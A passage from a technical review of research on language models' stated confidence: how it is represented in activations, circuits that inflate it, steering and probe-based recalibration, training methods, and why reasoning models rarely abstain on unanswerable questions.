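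Kumaran and colleagues consider storage and retrieval the main route. Their experiments show convincingly that this route exists, but patching and noising had only partial effects, so there may be other routes too.

They also tested a reasoning model, Magistral Small, on TriviaQA with traces of up to 1,024 tokens. Patching and swapping at the line break worked as before, but noising it had no effect. Probes could decode the stated confidence from tokens throughout the trace, increasingly well towards the end, so the model could probably recover the information from the trace. An intervention at one token may therefore fail in a reasoning model because the trace still contains the original signal. Magistral chose the highest grade about 92% of the time, which left few low-confidence answers to study.

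### What the stored signal adds to token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues found that the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only a small part of the variation in a model's stated confidence. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of it. Adding the activations at the line break explained another 38%.

They also tried steering, patching and noising at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first token, but none of these affected the stated confidence. The stated confidence evidently reflects an assessment of the finished answer as well as how readily the model produced it.

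Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a richer evaluation of the answer. However, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Much of what the stored signal adds must therefore concern something other than correctness.

A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Models first gave an answer and a confidence rating. In a separate step, they saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In 15 of the 16 pairings of four reasoning models with four question sets, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

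That difference alone proves little, because if a model declines whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict its choices very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict. In four models without reasoning traces, what remained still predicted whether the model would decline, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

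The activations showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe was applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to decline. It had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later decline, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct.

The removal test is less conclusive for reasoning models because their token probabilities are a weaker measure of correctness. The reasoning trace has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens all have high probability. In four of the seven comparisons available for reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

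The stored signal also predicts whether a model will reject its own answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its answers and asked whether they were correct. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones Gemma would reject. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best baseline that didn't use activations. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, and a probe that predicts its verdicts this well will also reproduce most of those mistakes.

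### A small circuit that raises confidence

Zhao and colleagues asked which parts of the network make the stated confidence figure too high. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on PopQA (14,267 factual questions), NQOpen (questions people typed into Google) and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Each model answered each question, then gave its confidence from 0 to 99.

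To find the responsible components, the researchers needed a quantity that changes smoothly when an activation changes. They used logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

S = (mean logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) − (mean logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30)

If a figure takes more than one token, only the first token counts. If the logits for the high figures average 14 and those for the low figures average 6, S is 8. Because S is a difference, raising every logit equally doesn't change it. When Zhao and colleagues altered the answers to PopQA questions, the change in S correlated with the change in stated confidence at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

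Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and asked for its confidence again. For example, if the model said with 90% confidence that the Kelsham bridge opened in 1871, and the right answer was 1874, they would put 1874 in the prompt as if the model had said it. A model that recognised the right answer should become more confident. Confidence sometimes rose, sometimes barely changed, and sometimes fell sharply. The researchers used only the sharp falls to look for network components, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average.

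For each connection between two components, they estimated

effect on S ≈ (signal with the wrong answer − signal with the right answer) × average gradient of S

This refines the attribution patching that Venhoff and colleagues used to choose a layer. Averaging the gradient over five points between the two prompts helps because an important connection can have a gradient near zero at any single point.

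In Qwen, which has 36 layers, almost all of the highest-ranked components were feed-forward blocks in layers 24 to 35. These blocks process each token separately. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on the other two datasets. In Llama, which has 28 layers, the components that mattered individually were several feed-forward blocks from layer 14 onwards and two attention heads in layers 13 and 14. Attention heads move information between tokens.

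Zhao and colleagues then tested whether this circuit was sufficient and necessary. Keeping only the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved roughly 70% or more of the difference in S between the two prompts, and the share levelled off above 85% as they kept more. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of S. In Qwen on PopQA, for example, S fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

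They also replaced each component's output at the last prompt token with its output from the right-answer prompt. In Qwen, replacing the ten outputs one at a time gave reductions in S that added up to about 20.3, but replacing all ten at once reduced S by only 8.5. The components must overlap considerably in what they do, so the size of one component's effect is a poor guide to how much of the overconfidence it causes.

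### Confidence in the answer given, right or wrong

The fall in confidence after a right answer replaces a wrong one could mean that the circuit lowers confidence for correct answers, or that the model assigns more confidence to the answer it gave than to any substitute. In a revised version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by testing other replacements in Qwen on PopQA.

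| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in S | Original top ten components recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the right answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer of the same type | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Substituting a plausible wrong answer lowered S 91% as much as substituting the right answer did, and led to the same ten components. So in the Kelsham example, replacing 1871 with 1880 would reduce confidence about as much as replacing it with the correct 1874. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit sets confidence according to the answer the model has committed to, and that whether the answer is true has little effect.

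This conclusion applies only to the cases they selected, where the right answer had lowered the model's confidence. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, they found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The model may therefore have other components that do respond to the truth.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) claim instead, in *ADVICE*, that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. They sampled up to 30 answers per question from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible confidence ratings after each answer. For most pairs of answers to the same question, these probabilities were nearly identical.

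Zhao and colleagues found large changes when they replaced an answer, but they had selected cases with large changes. Seo and colleagues compared the model's own answers, which may all have been plausible to the model. In both studies, stated confidence depended too little on whether the answer was right.

Training can change this. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, rewarding a clear difference in confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.69 on MMLU, which was not used in training.

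### Fitting the two accounts together

Kumaran and colleagues describe a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit whose output depends little on whether the answer is correct. Both accounts can be true because they concern different stages. Kumaran and colleagues mainly located where the assessment forms and how it reaches the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues studied which components turn the information there into a high or low confidence figure. A model could retrieve a somewhat informative assessment and then add a strong upward bias.

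The follow-up on commitment suggests a second way to reconcile them. The stored signal may mostly reflect how likely the model is to keep its answer. It would then be specific to that answer but only loosely related to correctness, and replacing the answer would lower confidence whether or not the replacement was right. The signal must still have some relation to correctness, since Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

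Neither study tests the link directly. Both include experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so researchers could swap that model's activations at the line break and check whether the circuit's output changes accordingly. If it did not, the circuit would probably be adding its bias independently of the stored assessment.

### Recalibration on PopQA and the constant-figure check

Zhao and colleagues next tried to correct the overconfidence by changing the ten highest-ranked components at the last prompt token. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average over prompts containing the right answer. Steering subtracted a multiple of the average difference in output between the wrong-answer and right-answer prompts. They calculated these averages from a small set of the selected cases and applied them to every question. The model had already given its answer, so its accuracy could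 not change.

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

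Steering achieved its lowest ECE at intermediate strengths in both models, 0.5 for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger steering disrupts useful confidence signals. They do not report AUROC, but readers can infer much of the change in discrimination from the accuracy and the two scores in the table.

Qwen got about 17% of the answers right. Its average confidence before steering was 66.1%, and subtracting the ECE of 0.492 leaves 16.9%. The result at strength 0.8 is consistent with that accuracy. A model that always states 0% has a squared error of 1 on each right answer and 0 on each wrong one, so at 17% accuracy its ECE and Brier score would both be 0.17. Strong steering had probably pushed nearly all of Qwen's confidence figures to zero.

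At 17% accuracy, stating 17% confidence on every answer would give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. Qwen scored 0.130 at strength 0.5, so its confidence still separated right from wrong answers to some extent.

Llama's accuracy can be estimated from the paper's appendix, which includes a comparison with temperature scaling. This is a standard correction applied to confidence figures after the model has produced them. It can move an 80% figure down towards 50% but never below it. If a model usually states high confidence and is usually wrong, the best temperature scaling can do is move all its figures close to 50%. After scaling, the ECE on Llama's PopQA answers was 0.302, which suggests that about 20% of them were right, about 30 points below 50%.

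Stating 20% on every answer would give a Brier score of 0.160. Mean ablation and steering at strength 0.6 both scored 0.161, so Llama's near-perfect ECE in these settings probably comes from giving almost the same low figure to every answer. At strength 0.5, the ECE is three times as high as at 0.6, but the Brier score of 0.146 is better than any constant figure could achieve. Llama's stated confidence at 0.5 therefore still partly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and choosing the strength by ECE would have lost that information.

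It is still unclear whether steering at 0.5 made either model better at recognising its errors. It may only have lowered confidence figures that already separated right from wrong answers just as well. Platt scaling, a correction applied afterwards, can do the same by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts each stated figure into a new one. Zhao and colleagues fitted the curve on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

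| Model and questions | ECE before correction | Platt scaling | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling had a lower ECE than steering in all four cases, even though the researchers chose the best steering strength on the same questions they used to score it. As long as its curve slopes upwards, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Two other corrections, isotonic regression and histogram binning, did worse than steering on some sets.

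On MMLU, steering reduced Llama's ECE by 57% but its Brier score only from 0.265 to 0.242. A model that stated 50% confidence on every question would score 0.25 regardless of its accuracy. Steering also lowered the ECE of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, much as it did for the small ones, from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA at strength 0.6. The paper gives no Brier score for Qwen2.5-7B, so its result can't be compared with the score from stating the same confidence every time.

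Zhao and colleagues present their method as a complement to corrections like Platt scaling. Its advantage over them is that the model itself writes the corrected figure. But the method subtracts the same vectors every time, so it adds no new information about which answers to doubt, whereas adaptive steering towards a probe's estimate does.

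## Does steering improve calibration or only change what is said?

Steering can make stated confidence more accurate if its strength varies from question to question and follows a good estimate of accuracy. Miao and Ungar did this with three models and cut their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 3 to 11. But the estimate came from a probe trained on right and wrong answers, and the steering vector only made the models state it. Adding a vector at a fixed strength mostly changes the general level of confidence. No published study seems to have steered a model inside a long reasoning trace and then measured both calibration and discrimination.

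### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, none of which has had reasoning training. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to try.

For each problem, they sampled 50 solutions and recorded the share that were right. They then trained a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the first prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen, the probe explained 55% of the variation in success rates on new problems. A second probe, trained on the confidence prompt, explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

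Each probe's weight vector gives its direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so they were about as close to perpendicular as two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be.

Two probes can make related predictions even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. For example, if two activation coordinates always rise and fall together, a probe that reads the first makes the same predictions as a probe that reads the second, although their cosine is zero. Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding several directions for each property. The strongest correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. The two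 signals overlap a little, but the models' stated confidence reflects little of what the accuracy probe can find.

### One strength for every question

The table shows average stated confidence, in per cent, when Miao and Ungar added their confidence vector at different strengths.

| Model and questions | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
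| Mistral, MATH | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

Llama's confidence on MATH, a set of math problems, changes almost linearly with steering strength. Mistral's changes less regularly, and Qwen's barely changes on TruthfulQA. A vector built from MATH alone also worked on the other question sets, raising Llama's average confidence on MMLU from 3.6% at the lowest strength to 76.2% at the highest. Vectors from the base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, though less smoothly. The confidence of Llama's instruction-tuned version dropped only from 87.8% to 85.8% at a strength of −0.25, then fell to 39.2% at −0.50.

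Steering at a fixed strength can improve calibration, even though there is no reason to expect it to lower confidence more on the problems the model gets wrong. Llama probably solved about 30% of the MATH problems, judging by its average confidence and its ECE. A fixed strength of −0.50 would bring its average confidence close to 30% without using information about individual problems.

### A separate strength for each question

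Miao and Ungar's two-stage method uses the accuracy probe to set the steering strength. They first correct the probe's estimates on held-out questions, so that the model answers about 25% of questions correctly when the estimate is 25%. They then measure average confidence at strengths from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1 and fit a smooth curve to the results. For a new question, they take the probe's corrected estimate as the target confidence and use the curve to find the strength that produces it.

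Suppose the probe estimates that Llama will solve a certain problem 25% of the time. In the table, −0.50 gives 29.3% and −0.75 gives 18.2%. The target is 4.3 points below the first figure, and the gap between the two is 11.1 points. With a straight line in place of the smooth curve, the strength is

−0.50 − 0.25 × (4.3 / 11.1) ≈ −0.60

The method then samples Llama's stated confidence 50 times with the vector added at that strength and averages the values. For a problem with an estimate of 71%, the strength would be about +0.50.

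The curve describes an average over questions, so a particular question may miss its target. Say Llama's unsteered confidence in this problem is 60%, about 15 points above its usual 45.3%. If the vector lowers every figure by the same 20 points, the steered figure will be about 40%, not 25%. Under that assumption,

steered confidence = probe's estimate + (unsteered confidence on this question − average unsteered confidence)

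The figure therefore mixes the probe's estimate with whatever the model would have said anyway.

These are the results on MATH. The last column is the average gap between the confidence for a question and the share of the 50 solutions that were right.

| Model | ECE, unsteered → steered | Brier score, unsteered → steered | Average gap, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.084 → 0.024 | 20.2 → 10.5 points |
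| Mistral-7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 0.159 → 0.021 | 40.0 → 9.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 0.167 → 0.035 | 36.9 → 11.8 points |

SteerConf, a method that combines confidence scores from cautious and confident prompts, had an ECE of 0.463, 0.243 and 0.195 on the same three models. The Brier scores look very low because Miao and Ungar compare confidence with a question's success rate, while most studies compare it with whether a single answer is right or wrong. These scores therefore can't be compared with Brier scores in other papers.

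The improvement is large, and some of it must come from more than a uniform shift in confidence. Mistral's average gap fell to 9.3 points, which would be hard to achieve by stating the same confidence for every question unless its success rates hardly varied. But the paper reports neither AUROC nor a result for the best fixed steering strength, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adjusting the strength to each question.

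### Is overconfidence a failure to read out what the model knows?

Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They hold that the activations already contain the information needed for an accurate confidence figure, but the model fails to use it when writing the figure. They argue that steering uses this information directly, whereas prompting and retraining make no use of it. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, and because it happens in a separate pass, it cannot make the solution worse. They take the transfer from base to instruction-tuned models as a sign that later training does not erase the confidence direction.

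The experiment supports part of this claim, because a linear probe could not predict success rates so well unless the activations held information about them. But finding that information took thousands of sampled solutions and an answer key. The probe might be detecting the problem's topic or length, which tend to correlate with difficulty, and the model may never use those features to judge its own chances of success. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model "knows" those chances.

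The more practical gap is that the results table has no row for the probe alone. The two-stage method already has a calibrated estimate before steering, and a system could simply show the user that number. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether steering improves on it. If the probe's own ECE were 0.02, steering would have made the estimate slightly worse. But if the unsteered confidence contained useful information that the probe missed, combining the two could work better than using either alone.

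*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports results for the probe itself, in reasoning models. The probe reads the activation at the boundary between the trace and the answer. Across two model families and four sets of factual questions, it beat stated confidence on all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score, with an ECE 5 to 38 times lower. The method then uses fine-tuning, not steering, to bring the model's stated confidence closer to the probe's estimate. It replaces the confidence figure in the model's own traces with the probe's score, keeps the traces whose wording still fits the new figure, and trains the model on them. The ECE of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that reasoning models underuse information in their activations, and that fine-tuning can bring it out without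 a steering vector.

Averaging over 50 samples also makes the steered confidence figures look more accurate than the single figure a user would normally see. At the sampling temperature Miao and Ungar used, single figures may vary a lot. A standard deviation of 20 points would alone add about 0.04 to the squared error of a single figure, more than Llama's reported Brier score of 0.024. The paper does not give the actual spread.

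### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

Miao and Ungar's probe runs before the model starts its solution, so it can estimate only how often the model solves that problem, not whether a particular answer is right. In the Kelsham example, if a model answers 1874 on some runs and 1871 on others, both answers would get the same target.

This limits discrimination in a way that overall scores may not show. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and gets the first right eight times and the second right twice. It always states 80% confidence on the first and 20% on the second, so the ECE is zero. There are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 64 of them, the two tie in 32, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, so AUROC is 0.80. But confidence can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question,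 because it is the same for all ten.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* acknowledges that the high overall AUROC mainly reflects which questions the model knows. An experiment by Yuan and colleagues also shows that a probe can be excellent at identifying hard problems but poor at identifying wrong answers. Their error probe separated right traces from wrong ones very well in Qwen2.5-3B, but it was much less useful for choosing among 12 solutions to the same problem. It chose a right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote, although 88% of the problems had at least one right solution. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

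A model's confidence that it can answer a question may be enough to decide whether to send that question to a human expert, but checking a finished answer requires a confidence estimate for that particular answer. *CALIBER* therefore trains the two separately. It compares confidence before thinking with the success rate over a group of answers, and confidence after thinking with whether the individual answer is correct.

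### The reasoning contamination result

Miao and Ungar also report that solving a problem interferes with judging it, which they call the reasoning contamination effect. They computed a confidence direction as the difference in means between high- and low-confidence cases, and an accuracy direction as the difference in means between high- and low-accuracy cases. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B only for its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When they asked for both confidence and a solution in the same prompt, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

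Because the cosine is −0.63, each step of length 1 towards higher confidence also moves the activation 0.63 towards the low-accuracy cases. This fits their observation that the model solved fewer problems when they steered confidence more strongly with the joint prompt. But large steering vectors often damage output, and without a comparison against random directions it is hard to attribute the drop to the angle between the confidence and accuracy directions. They ask for confidence in a separate pass because of this damage.

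The name of the effect is misleading. The joint prompt tells the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem step by step, so the model gives its rating before writing any reasoning. Miao and Ungar also state that they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout. If that includes this experiment, they took the measurement before the model had written either the rating or the solution, so the angle changed because of an instruction to solve the problem, not because of any reasoning about it.

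They suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of progress, and so becomes more confident on the problems that are hardest for it. The simplest check of this hypothesis would be to measure how closely confidence followed accuracy under the joint prompt, which the paper does not report.

Reasoning models usually work in the opposite order, giving the confidence figure after the trace. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration mostly improved as the trace went on, so reasoning does not always make calibration worse. The contamination result is still a reason to be cautious about steering vectors. If changing the prompt can reverse the relation between two directions, a vector taken from a bare question about confidence may behave differently in the middle of a long trace, and researchers would have to test it there.

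### Steering towards ambiguity

Models may also be overconfident because they overlook a second reading of the question. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested whether a direction for ambiguity could correct this. To find the direction, they took 907 pairs of sentences, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other", and subtracted the average activation of the clear sentences from that of the ambiguous ones. They did this separately for four types of ambiguity, in seven models with about 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

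In their main tests, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, because stated confidence was less well calibrated. Steering helped only occasionally. On the open questions in AmbigQA, it lowered the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.543 to 0.458. This required a vector twice as long as the average activation, and it also lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 0.554 to 0.504. When the researchers asked the same model to state its confidence on multiple-choice questions, steering made little difference.

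They also ran two checks that most steering studies omit. The first compared the ambiguity vector with 20 random directions. The vector beat most of them in some settings, but not consistently across question sets and confidence measures. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing an overconfident model in any direction, which tends to flatten its probabilities.

For the second check, they applied standard corrections, such as Platt scaling, to the confidence scores of both the steered and the unsteered model. If steering only lowers confidence overall, a correction can do the same for the unsteered model, and the steered model's advantage disappears. They measured this advantage with AUC-EURO, which scores how useful the confidence would be for making decisions. The advantage disappeared in six of the seven models and remained only in Llama-3.3-70B.

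One of their examples shows that steering can make a model express doubt that isn't justified. They asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, it correctly answered 1935, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With the ambiguity vector added, it called the question slightly ambiguous, falsely claiming that a successor had been chosen in 2011, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 4.

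Fine-tuning worked much better than steering. Nikas and colleagues trained models while penalizing changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions, which reduced the calibration error on AmbigQA to 0.090. The error was 0.127 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.136 with the same penalty applied using random directions. The ambiguity directions helped, but most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself.

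### Adding the probe's output to the answer probabilities

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) describe their method in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* as steering, though it does not add a vector to the activations. For each option of a multiple-choice question, a probe uses the activations to predict how far the model's probability is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The method adds these predictions to the probabilities.

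Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the model's answer changes from the first option to the second. CORAL can therefore improve accuracy, which a method that only adjusts the confidence figure cannot do.

On MMLU, CORAL raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 61.3% to 64.2% and lowered its ECE from 0.185 to 0.033. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9% but ECE barely changed, from 0.032 to 0.031. The probes also improved accuracy on four other question sets without retraining. The paper does not report AUROC. Because the answers change, the lower Brier scores reflect better answers as well as better confidence.

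CORAL uses a probe's estimate directly, which is close to the comparison missing from the two-stage method. Its success suggests that the supervised probe accounts for most of the improvement in calibration in both methods, although CORAL covers only multiple-choice questions and 7-billion-parameter models without long reasoning traces.

### Training a model to state its confidence

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason, answer and then give a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the same reward Damani and colleagues used in RLCR, since 1 − (p − 1)² equals 2p − p².

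After training, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence on every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model was doing more than stating its average success rate. The correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that were right also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52, which lowering all the stated confidences by the same amount could not have caused. This is stronger evidence of better discrimination than the steering studies offer, though it again concerns differences between questions.

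Part of the improvement was a general drop in confidence, from an average of 87% to 40%, and this drop was too large on easier questions. On TriviaQA, the trained model answered 68% of questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was only about 48%. Its ECE was 0.211, only slightly better than the 0.242 before training. Over all five question sets, ECE fell from 0.408 to 0.119, which is less impressive than the headline figure.

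In Guo and colleagues' comparison, their model reached an ECE of 0.036, against 0.185 for temperature scaling and 0.166 for a version of temperature scaling that adapts to the input. But temperature scaling can't lower confidence past 50%, and the model got well under half of these questions right. Platt scaling, which can, would have been a harder test, as it was for Zhao and colleagues.

They also trained a version that writes an explicit marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, wherever a step seems unreliable. A right answer without the marker earned 5 points, a right answer with it 3.5, a wrong answer with it 0, and a wrong answer without it −2. The results across six question sets imply the following rates:

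| Model | Wrong answers with the marker | Right answers with the marker | AUROC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 3% | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| After training | 82% | 36% | 0.73 | 1.29 |

The trained model flagged far more of its errors, which is useful if each flag triggers a search for evidence. But it also flagged many more correct answers, and the two measures of discrimination moved in opposite directions. On these numbers, the training mostly lowered the threshold for expressing doubt. The comparison is rough because the untrained model often failed to give a final answer in the required format, which counts as an error.

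### Studies of long traces

Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing steering inside a long trace. Since each proposed answer is right or wrong, they could have calculated ECE and AUROC from their confidence figures before and after steering, but they report neither.

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) adjusts steering during multi-step reasoning according to the model's current uncertainty. The method improved accuracy on every commonsense and mathematics dataset tested, while two methods with fixed directions sometimes lowered it. Adjusting steering this way could in principle improve discrimination, but the paper evaluates only accuracy and speed.

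*Believe Your Model* (2026) presents SelfStepConf, a method that works while the model reasons, and judges the resulting confidence by AUROC. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.92 for Qwen3-14B but stayed at about 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. AUROC alone can't show whether the confidence scores are too high overall.

Reporting only ECE or only AUROC can hide a large loss in the other measure. On TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT, improved ECE from 0.369 to 0.152, but AUROC worsened from 0.76 to 0.64.

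### Measurements that separate calibration from wording

In the most informative single test, which Nikas and colleagues ran, researchers fit the same kind of correction to the steered and unsteered confidence figures on one set of questions, then compare the corrected figures on another set. If the steered figures still have a better Brier score with the answers held fixed, steering has added information about which answers are right.

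When a probe sets the steering strength, the results need a separate row for the probe's estimate, next to the one for the best fixed strength. Another control would shuffle the strengths so that each question gets one intended for a different question. This would keep average confidence roughly the same but break its link to the individual question. If an improvement remained after shuffling, it could not have come from the probe.

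Researchers should calculate AUROC twice, once over all answers and once comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question. The second calculation tests whether confidence is related to the correctness of the particular answer. It requires several samples per question, which Miao and Ungar already have, but the model would also need to give a separate confidence score after writing each answer. Researchers should evaluate these individual scores as well as their averages, because individual scores are what users see.

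A model can hedge more without its hedges becoming better predictors of whether its answers are right, so hedging needs a separate check. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that models consistently acknowledged uncertainty more often after being trained to think. Those acknowledgements often did not predict whether the answer was right, and sometimes answers with them were right less often than answers without them. If steering adds hedges to a trace, researchers can ask the steered model for a confidence figure and let it choose between answering and passing. If only the hedges change, steering has altered the wording. If hedging, stated confidence and the rate of passing each change as much on right answers as on wrong ones, steering has moved the threshold.

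## Why reasoning models guess when they should decline

Reasoning models often give a definite answer to a question that has none, and in most comparisons reasoning training makes this more common. Reinforcement learning usually uses only solvable problems, so models are never rewarded for declining. Many traces mention that information is missing but still end in an answer, though some models more often fail to detect the gap. Training a model on some unanswerable problems, or telling it to decline them, makes it abstain much more often, usually with only slightly worse performance on answerable questions.

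### Kinds of unanswerable question

Researchers have used questions like these to test abstention:

| Kind | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | How much prednisone should I give my dog, at 5 mg per kg? | The user has not given the dog's weight |
| Ambiguity | Who is the prime minister? | The user has not named a country |
| False assumption | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Leopards have no wings |
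| Unknown fact | Where are all aliens located? | Nobody knows |

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) add subjective questions and questions whose answer may have changed since the model was trained. They count a reply as an abstention if it asks for the dog's weight or points out that leopards have no wings, even without the words "I don't know".

The Kelsham question fits none of these kinds, because it has a correct answer, the year the bridge opened, that the model lacks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has no category for such questions. Most of the evidence on abstention therefore concerns defective questions, and a model could learn to detect those without getting any better at abstaining when it lacks the answer.

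### Abstention before and after reasoning training

AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about someone who has 12 apples and gives away 5 might become "How many apples are left?"

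Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each final answer was an abstention, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the tested model declines. Recall doesn't count answerable questions, so a change in recall could be just a threshold shift. Kirichenko and colleagues chose recall because the models seldom declined when they shouldn't have.

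Two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, had abstention recall 24% lower on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Recall was lower even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 answered more of the solvable questions correctly than Qwen2.5 did. Letting s1.1 think for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it on another.

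Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which helps show when abstention declines. Abstention fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But on questions with missing context, the sharpest drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions.

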